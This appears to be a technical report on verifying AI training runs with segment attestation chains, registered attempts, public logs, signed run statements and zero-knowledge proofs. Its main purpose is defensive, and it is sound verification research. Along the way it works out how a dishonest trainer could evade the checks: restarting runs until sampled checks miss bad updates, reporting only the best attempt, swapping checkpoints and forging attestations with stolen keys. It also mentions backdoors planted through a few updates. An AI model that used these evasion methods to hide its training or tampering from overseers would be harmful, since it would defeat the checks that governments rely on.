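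The state link holds, because $A_1$ contains the hash of the state that $Q_2$ loaded. Each attestation is genuine, and together they correctly describe how the second model was trained. But the two runs are not independent, since they share a quarter of their training. The record also shows 8,000 steps of machine time, when the machines executed only 7,000 (not counting the steps lost in the crash). A trainer who has to account for every machine-hour has gained 83 minutes for undeclared work.

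A signed run identifier that is unique to each attempt prevents this, because $A_1$ and $Q_2$ then have different identifiers. The signed segment number fixes an attestation's place within its attempt. If the trainer reuses the first attempt's identifier in $Q_2$, the verifier can check the record link. If $Q_2$ doesn't contain the hash of $A_1$, the chain breaks. If it does, $A_1$ has two successors, which the verifier can see because the trainer has presented both runs.

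The record link reduces the number of combinations a verifier will accept. Suppose the trainer runs all three segments twice, on machines that reproduce every state bit for bit. A verifier who checks only state links would accept either attestation for each segment, and therefore any of $2^3 = 8$ chains. If the verifier also checks the record link, only the two chains that describe an attempt that took place will pass.

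### When a replay is harmless

All eight chains end with the same model, so for many purposes the choice between them doesn't matter. Liu and Sharma treat each training step as deterministic, counting any random seeds as part of the state or the data. On that assumption, an old attestation of segment 2 shows as well as a new one that certain code and data turn $S_{1000}$ into $S_{2500}$. A reader who only wants to know whether the test questions were in the training data can therefore rely on the old attestation.

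If the machines round differently each time, a new execution ends in a slightly different state with a different hash. The old attestation describes only the old state, so the state link fails if segment 3 continued from the new one. A replay is a problem for verifiers who care about the execution itself, such as when it took place, on which machines, or how many times.

### Reporting only the preferred attempt

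A trainer who runs segment 3 twenty times from the state at step 2,500, with a different seed each time, has twenty genuine attestations. Each contains the hash of $A_2$ and forms a valid chain. If the trainer presents only the one with the best test score, a nonce for each attempt doesn't help, because the verifier doesn't know how many nonces should have come back. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of passing some test by luck. The chance that at least one of the twenty passes is

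$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The reader needs to know that there were twenty attempts, so the trainer has to register each one with a record keeper before starting it, when nobody knows the result. The approved program can enforce this by refusing to start without proof of registration.

Registration doesn't cover attempts on machines that produce no attestations. A trainer could try twenty seeds on such machines and register only the best. To prevent this, the registrar can choose the seed after the trainer has registered. The trainer could still test the assigned seed off the record and abandon the attempt if the results looked bad, but the abandoned registration would remain on the list.

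### One attempt for each nonce

Liu and Sharma's verifier allows one attempt for each nonce and rejects the run if the trainer aborts it. Without this rule, a dishonest trainer could keep restarting the run until the checks missed every bad update, because the signing program re-runs only about 1% of updates.

They estimate that this would take about 100 full training runs, which they consider impractical. But the number depends heavily on how many updates are bad. If the program catches every bad update it checks, a run with $k$ bad updates passes with probability $0.99^k$, and the trainer needs $1/0.99^k$ attempts on average.

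| Bad updates | Chance that one attempt passes | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 1.04 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 250 | 8% | 12 |
| 458 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 |

The estimate of 100 attempts applies to a run with about 458 bad updates. With 250 bad updates, the trainer would need only about 12 attempts, and could stop each failed one as soon as a check began. So the rule is necessary to guard against attacks of moderate size. It makes almost no difference for an attack as small as the four updates that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, because the first attempt will probably pass.

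The rule also rejects honest runs that crash. The example run crashes at step 1,130, so its trainer would have to start again from step 0 with a new nonce. At five seconds a step, the whole run takes 5.6 hours. If crashes came at random and as often as the unplanned interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training, one every 3.1 hours, only about one attempt in six would finish.

Simply allowing restarts would make cheating much easier. Suppose a trainer wants 1,000 bad updates that fill four of the 250-step stretches between saves. The checks run on the trainer's own GPUs, so the trainer can see one begin, kill the process, call it a crash and resume from the last save. Getting 250 updates in a row past the checks takes about

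$$\frac{0.99^{-250}-1}{0.01} \approx 1{,}130$$

steps on average. All four stretches together take about 4,500 steps, little more than one honest run. If the trainer had to get all 1,000 past the checks without resuming, it would take about 2.3 million.

### Keeping aborted attempts on the record

An alternative is to accept crashes but keep every attempt on the record. For a segment chain, it could work as follows:

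1. Before a segment starts, the trainer registers the run, the segment number, the attempt number, the previous attestation and the hash of the state to be loaded, along with the code, data and settings.
2. The registrar returns a nonce and a signed receipt.
3. The protected program checks the receipt, loads the registered state and includes the nonce in every attestation it signs.
4. After a crash, the trainer registers a new attempt that names the failed one. It has to use the latest attested state, and the same code, data and settings. The trainer has to record any change as a branch.
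5. The verifier confirms that every registration led to a planned stop, the end of the run or another registered attempt.

Suppose that in the example run, segment 2 fails once while loading its checkpoint. The register then has four entries.

| Registered start | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Segment 1, from step 0 | 1 | Crashed at step 1,130, last attestation at step 1,000 |
| Segment 2, from step 1,000 | 1 | Crashed while loading, no attestation |
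| Segment 2, from step 1,000 | 2 | Planned stop at step 2,500 |
| Segment 3, from step 2,500 | 1 | End of the run |

An honest trainer that reloads the last save loses only the steps taken since then. Retrying a failed attempt from that save does little for a dishonest trainer, because the save includes the random-number state, so the retry repeats the same steps apart from rounding differences.

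The register adds little overhead. Lablup's 73 automatic retries would have produced only 73 short entries, and a few seconds' wait for a receipt is short compared with the median of 11 minutes between those attempts. But the registrar has to be reachable at every restart, or the machines sit idle. The trainer also has to reveal its failures, which a company may dislike. The largest burden is probably the verifier's time, since a run like K2-Horizon's would produce dozens of legitimate retries to investigate.

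Liu and Sharma's tape, their signed record of every step, would need an additional rule because of the random checks. If a process dies during a check, the trainer should have to repeat the steps since the last save and reproduce the results already on the tape. A checked update takes roughly twice as long as an ordinary one, so about 2% of honest crashes would fall during a check, or about eight in a run with 419 unplanned interruptions. The cheating trainer with 1,000 bad updates would need about 45 crashes, all during checks, which is too many to put down to chance.

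Liu and Sharma's software already streams the tape to the verifier during training, so the verifier could keep the part recorded before a crash. But each result would have to reach the verifier before the program decides whether to check it. Otherwise the trainer could see the decision, kill the process and hold back the record. Reproducing the old results also requires machines that round identically, which is hard to guarantee if the crash destroyed one of them.

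### Different histories for different verifiers

A trainer who reports to two governments could show one of them a run that stopped at step 2,500 and the other a run that continued to step 4,000. Both attestation chains would be valid, and neither government could find the contradiction from its own copy alone.

A public append-only log gives different parties a common record. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for such logs. The log checks who signed a statement, adds it and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. Nobody should be able to change, delete or reorder entries afterwards. If a log gives different parties contradictory proofs, the standard calls this equivocation.

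These logs are often Merkle trees, so a few hashes are enough to prove that an entry is present. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose a verifier saved the root $r_4$ when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies $r_{5\text{–}8}$, the hash that covers the four new entries, and the verifier checks that

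$$r_8 = h(r_4 \,\|\, r_{5\text{–}8})$$

If the operator had removed or altered one of the first four entries, the old root would no longer be consistent with the new one. Birkholz and colleagues require every log to prove that an entry is present but make consistency proofs optional, so a verifier should choose a log that offers them.

A dishonest operator could still maintain two logs, each consistent with its own past, and show one to each government. The governments therefore have to compare roots. If their roots differ for the same number of entries, the operator has signed two contradictory roots, and the governments can prove it. If one government has a longer log, the other can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots. The trainer should not run the log alone. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a trainer to register one statement with several logs, so a cheater would have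 to corrupt all of them.

A log alone doesn't stop selective reporting. Birkholz and colleagues point out that whoever issues statements can submit only some of them, and advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. This exposes an attestation that the trainer shows privately but keeps out of the log, but not one the trainer shows to nobody. The register of attempts covers that case, and the log is a good place to keep it. The standard lets a log set its own conditions for new entries, so the log could refuse an attestation for any attempt whose start the trainer never registered. These conditions must also be in the log, so that a verifier can check that nobody relaxed them during the run.

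Log entries may not be in the order in which the trainer's machines signed the statements, unless the log's conditions guarantee it. For example, the trainer could hold back $A_2$ and submit it after $A_3$. The record link still establishes that $A_2$ came first, because $A_3$ contains its hash.

A trainer who doesn't want to publish details can register only the hash of an attestation and show the attestation itself to selected verifiers. The verifiers can use the hash to confirm that they all received the same attestation. But the log couldn't check the contents, so the fields that link an attestation to its registered start would have to remain readable.

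### What each record detects

The table assumes that each attempt has its own signed identifier. An endpoint statement does not record attempts, and an itemised statement is complete only if the trainer lists every attempt. The control service behind an observed statement has a count of the attempts on the machines it controls.

| Evidence | Old attestation shown as a new execution | Attempts joined at a shared checkpoint | Only the preferred attempt reported | Different histories for different verifiers |
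|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and state links only | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Full segment chain, nonces chosen by the trainer | Detected only if the verifier has seen it before | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Full segment chain, nonces from outside | Detected | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Full segment chain, every attempt registered in a public log | Detected | Detected | Detected for attempts on attested machines | Detected if the verifiers compare roots |
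| Endpoint statement | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Itemised statement | Detected if the entries are honest | Detected if the entries are honest | Detected if the trainer lists every attempt | Not detected |
| Observed statement | Detected | Detected | Detected for attempts the service started | Detected only if the verifiers compare statements |

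## One signed statement over all the segments, and what rests on its signer

A segment chain shows how one model was produced, but the trainer decides where the chain stops and which branches to show. A run-level statement can settle both if it lists the segment attestations instead of replacing them, and if someone other than the trainer signs it after the run ends. The obvious signer is whoever recorded each start, such as the registrar or the control service.

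### What the combined statement contains

For the example run, with every attempt registered, the statement would have these fields.

| Field | Content for the example run |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | $h(R)$ |
| Declared start | $h(S_0)$ |
| Number of segments | 3 |
| Segment list | Merkle root over $h(A_1)$, $h(A_2)$ and $h(A_3)$, in that order |
| Registered attempts | 3 |
| Abandoned branches | None |
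| Steps executed | 4,130, including 130 lost in a crash |
| Final weights | Hash of the weights in $S_{4000}$ |
| Status | Closed |
| Signature | Signature over all the other fields |

The verifier then does the following:

1. Check the signature and the status, and look in the public log for a second statement about the same run.
2. Hash the three attestations, rebuild the Merkle root and compare it with the one in the statement.
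3. Check the segment chain as before, including both links at each restart and the hash of the final weights.
4. Compare the number of attempts with the register, and confirm that each one led to a listed segment, a listed branch or a recorded crash.
5. Add up the steps. The chain's 4,000 and the 130 lost ones make 4,130, which at five seconds each is 5 hours and 44 minutes of machine time.

If segment 3 had gone back to step 1,500, the statement would list one abandoned branch of 1,000 steps, with the hash of its last attestation, $A_2$. The total would then be 5,130 steps.

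The chain already has an end if the declaration fixes the number of steps and the trainer keeps to it. But a trainer may extend a run or stop it early, and the chain from $A_1$ to $A_3$ looks the same whether training ended at step 4,000 or continued for another 500 steps on different data. Once the signer has closed the run, the registrar can refuse any further start under its identifier. The registrar can also set a deadline for closing the run, so that a run still open past the deadline attracts attention.

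The count of branches matters more. Without the combined statement, a trainer who shows the shortened chain $A_1$, $A_2'$, $A_3$ and withholds $A_2$ hasn't signed anything false. With the combined statement, somebody has signed that there were no abandoned branches, and $A_2$ would prove this false if it came to light, for instance through a former employee.

### Folding the chain into one proof

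The verifier doesn't have to read every segment. A short cryptographic proof can show that a program ran correctly, and checking it is much faster than running the program. If the proof also reveals nothing about the program's private inputs, it is a zero-knowledge proof. In a recursive proof, the program also checks an earlier proof, so checking the newest proof confirms all the earlier ones.

For the example run, it would work like this:

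1. The first program run checks the signature on $A_1$ and the declared start. Its proof $\pi_1$ makes public the count 1, the saved state $h(S_{1000})$ and the record hash $h(A_1)$.
2. The second run checks $\pi_1$, the signature on $A_2$ and both links. Its proof $\pi_2$ makes public the count 2, $h(S_{2500})$ and $h(A_2)$.
3. The third run does the same with $\pi_2$ and $A_3$, and the verifier receives only $\pi_3$.

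The proof $\pi_3$ shows that a valid chain of three segments leads from $h(S_0)$ to $h(S_{4000})$, but it doesn't rule out other chains. A trainer could fold the shortened chain just as easily, so the verifier still needs the signer's count of attempts and branches.

This kind of proof still relies on the hardware that signed the attestations. A more ambitious kind proves the training itself. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system, called Kaizen. After each training step, Kaizen produces a commitment to the new weights and a proof that covers the whole run so far. The number of steps doesn't have to be known in advance, and the proof's size and checking time don't grow as the run gets longer. A restart needs no separate state link, because the next proof has to start from the last committed weights.

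Such proofs are still very slow to produce. The table shows the published times per step and what they would mean for 4,000 steps.

| System | Model | Proving time per step | Time for 4,000 steps | Final proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes | 61 days | 1.36 MB, checked in 103 ms |
| SUMMER | Recurrent text model, 12 million parameters | 70 seconds | 3.2 days | 165 kB, checked in 20 ms |
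| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model of unstated size, adapters only | 17–31 seconds | 19–35 hours | 4–6 MB, checked in under 200 ms |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3–13 billion parameters, adapters only | 122–249 seconds | 5.6–11.5 days | Proves single steps |

The second row comes from *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) and the third from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025). The last two systems only cover fine-tuning that leaves the original model fixed and trains small added matrices, called adapters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which collects many of the published figures, puts the proof of one such step at about 1,000 times the work of the step itself. In the paper's own tests, proving a step on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of text took 327 seconds and didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU.

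Part of the reason is that these proofs use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, while GPUs are built for fast, rounded arithmetic. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. Xia and colleagues note that these values take up about 2.9 terabytes for one adapter step on a 7-billion-parameter model, so the prover has to work through the model layer by layer.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove the training by proving something about the finished model instead. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks some test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts of the computation that the paper measured took 131 seconds to prove, and this time doesn't depend on the length of the training run. An auditor could use the method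 to test whether a model has memorised particular exam questions. However, the proof gives no information about gaps between attested segments, and a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test texts.

### A design for proving large runs

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to make proofs affordable for the first, longest stage of training a large model. The trainer commits to every step but proves only a random sample of them:

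1. Before training, the trainer publishes one hash covering a private specification of the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. The auditor publishes a commitment to a secret random seed.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer performs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. This "genesis proof" ties the declaration to working machines.
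3. At every later step, the trainer hashes six sets of intermediate values per layer, along with the weights and the optimiser state, and adds the result to a hash chain.
4. Devices on the network cables between machines record a tag, a keyed hash of the traffic, for each step. The tag goes into the same chain.
5. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link together with the number of steps. Only then does the auditor reveal the seed, which determines the steps, layers and values that the trainer has to prove.

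The signature in the last step does much the same job as the combined statement, since it fixes the run's start, length and end. Because the auditor signs, the trainer can't close the run twice with different endings. As with SciCheck's samples, the trainer mustn't be able to predict which steps the auditor will pick, so the auditor has to keep the seed secret until the end. Rival governments might prefer a public source of randomness, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow in one version of the design.

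When the trainer writes all the records, it could invent a complete and consistent set of hashes for training that never took place. The network devices address this weakness by requiring the values in a proof to also appear in traffic that somebody else observed. Training in this design is repeatable bit for bit, so the trainer can recreate the exact messages when the auditor asks about a step. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the devices. The weaker version uses programmable network cards that attest to their own software, which is easier to install but gives less protection against a government that can tamper with the cards. Neither version captures traffic between GPUs inside one machine, or anything on a cluster without devices.

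The estimated overhead for the trainer is about 2–10%. Most of it comes from making training repeatable, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6–8.2%, depending on the length of the texts. The rest is mainly hashing, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated at 0.5–1.5% without building the finished version. The measurements exclude a common way of splitting each layer across GPUs, for which repeatable training currently slows communication much more.

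The proofs add to the cost. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3, proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Checking a single operation within a step would cost about $12. The suggested mix of checks would cost about $326,000, or a third of a percent of a $100 million training budget, but it includes only ten complete steps. If 1% of all steps were bad and the auditor checked 1,000 steps thoroughly, the chance of missing every bad one would be about 0.004%, but 1,000 complete proofs would cost about $14 million.

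Nobody has built the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype in about three years and list 13 problems to solve first. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights, in the GPUs' own rounded arithmetic. Nobody has done this for a complete language model.

### What happens to this design when a run restarts

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require the trainer to keep complete checkpoints so it can replay a step the auditor asks about. They also describe a version that divides the run into windows, each with its own signed closing record and its own checks, so the trainer can delete old data sooner. But they give no rule for continuing the hash chain after a crash or a rollback.

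One could probably add such a rule. When segment 1 of the example run crashes, the chain already has links up to step 1,130. Segment 2 repeats steps 1,001 to 1,130, and because training is exactly repeatable, it should produce the same links again. The auditor could require these links to match before accepting step 1,131. The repeated steps should also produce the same traffic, and therefore the same tags, if the new machines divide the work the same way. Even four steps of off-record training on these machines would leave tags that match nothing in the chain, so this test would be much more sensitive than metering machine time.

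Without such a rule, honest runs would fail checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest comparing the step count seen on the network with the count in the chain, but every crash makes the two differ. Hardware also makes silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run the size of Llama 3's, and repeating a step wouldn't reproduce such an error. An engineer who goes back and skips a bad batch, as Google's did with PaLM, departs from the committed data order. The specification would need an amendment for each of these branches.

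Substituted checkpoints are harder to detect, because a trainer who swaps the state between two steps adds only one transition that doesn't follow from the specification. An auditor who samples 1,000 of 100,000 steps has a 1% chance of checking it. Always checking the first step after a restart would help against an intruder who tampers with storage, but a dishonest trainer can make the swap elsewhere.

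At the estimated prices, checking one forward-pass operation and one weight-update operation at every step would cost the auditor about $2.4 million per 100,000 steps. These checks should reveal a state that someone had trained further, but they would miss an edit confined to a layer the auditor hadn't picked.

### When a signer can't be trusted

Every record described so far depends on someone's signing key. In the combined statement, the hardware signs the segments and the control service signs the whole, so the effect of a failure depends on which of them fails.

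An attacker who has extracted the key of the machine that signs segment 3 can write a false $A_3$ that names $S_{2500}$ as the loaded state and any weights as the result. Both links hold and the count is right, so neither the chain nor the combined statement reveals the forgery. Scher and Thiergart point out that whoever has a chip's key can also fake the chip's location, so the supposed machine may be somewhere that no meter or inspector reaches. Researchers have published physical attacks that undermine the attestation keys of current hardware, and a trainer who owns the machines has the physical access they require.

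Some checks would still work. The thief can't change $A_1$ or $A_2$ if a log accepted them before the theft. If the verifier re-runs the right part of segment 3, it would expose the forgery, because training from $S_{2500}$ on the declared data doesn't produce the false result. If dozens of machines each have to sign for their own part of a checkpoint, one stolen key isn't enough to forge the whole checkpoint. After someone discovers the theft, the manufacturer can cancel the key, and the verifier can still accept the attestations that the log recorded before the theft.

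A dishonest control service can leave out a branch, understate the number of attempts or sign different statements for different governments, but it can't invent a segment without the segment keys. A verifier who reads the segments themselves would still notice a broken state link. This is the main advantage of the combined statement over one that rests on the service's observations alone. Two conflicting statements about the same run would prove the service dishonest if the governments compared them. But if the service runs on the same make of hardware as the training program, one physical attack could break both. It would be safer for the verifier to host the service, or for several parties to sign.

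If the trainer holds every key, the signatures only show that the trainer has committed to one story.

| Who is dishonest | What they can falsify | What can still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with one segment key | The contents of that machine's attestations | Earlier log entries, other machines' signatures, re-running the segment |
| Control service | The count of attempts and branches, the declared end | Segment attestations, the public register, comparing statements |
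| Trainer who signs everything | The whole history | Re-running, independent network devices, staff who come forward |

Even in the last case, the statement has some value if the trainer has to publish it early. The trainer then can't change its account to fit an inspector's questions, and the inspector has specific claims to test by re-running parts of the training.

### Costs, and when a simpler statement is enough

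The segment records take up little space. With 466 interruptions, Meta's Llama 3 run would have 467 segments. If each attestation and its certificates take up 5 kilobytes, which is a guess, the whole chain comes to about 2.3 megabytes. To show that one segment belongs under the Merkle root, the signer supplies nine hashes, or 288 bytes.

| Record | What someone has to store | What the verifier does | Main extra cost |
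|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint statement | A few kilobytes | Checks one signature | Almost none |
| Segment chain | About 2.3 MB | Checks 467 signatures and both links at each restart | Hashing every checkpoint |
| Combined statement | The chain and a few kilobytes | The same, plus the counts | Registering every start |
| Recursive proof over the chain | Probably under 2 MB | Checks one proof and the signer's count | Minutes of proving |
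| Recursive proof of training | 165 kB to 6 MB | Checks one proof in under a second | At least 1,000 times the training for a large model, on current figures |
| Sampled proofs with network devices | 81 TB for the last 100 steps' weights | Chooses samples and checks proofs of about 200 kB | An estimated 2–10% of training, plus proofs |

The "minutes of proving" are a rough estimate too. At the speeds Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, one GPU would need about five minutes to prove the hashing of all 467 attestations, and the signature checks would add to that. A verifier who can easily read 2.3 megabytes has little reason to use a proof instead. A recursive proof over the chain makes more sense if the trainer wants to hide details such as how often the machines failed and what code changed between segments.

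In all of these except the proofs of training, the final weights are the largest thing to check. At 16 bits per weight, a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes. One machine would need about 24 minutes to hash it at the speed measured for PAL\*M.

An endpoint statement is enough when the reader trusts the trainer and only wants to identify the data and code behind a model, or when the model is small enough to retrain from scratch. It can also be enough when the run never stops and one trusted process holds the state throughout. Ge, Qu and colleagues built a system of this kind for training on private data in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). A protected region of the CPU keeps the weights and optimiser state, ordinary GPUs compute the gradients, and the protected program secretly repeats about one step in ten. If all the checks pass, it issues a single certificate at the end.

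The overhead was 4.4–14.9% for fine-tuning small language models, compared with eight to nine times the training time if the protected processor did everything. With one step in ten checked, the chance of catching at least one bad step is 98.5% if there are 40 but 34% if there are four. When a check fails, the program stops and can save a flag that blocks later certificates. Ge and colleagues note that the flag requires storage protected against rollback.

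Once a run has restarted, the segment chain is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the test questions were in the training data. The combined statement is worth the extra work for a verifier who wants to know how many attempts there were, how much computation they used, or whether the run is actually over. That includes most governments checking an agreement to limit AI development, and they would need a say in who signs the statement.
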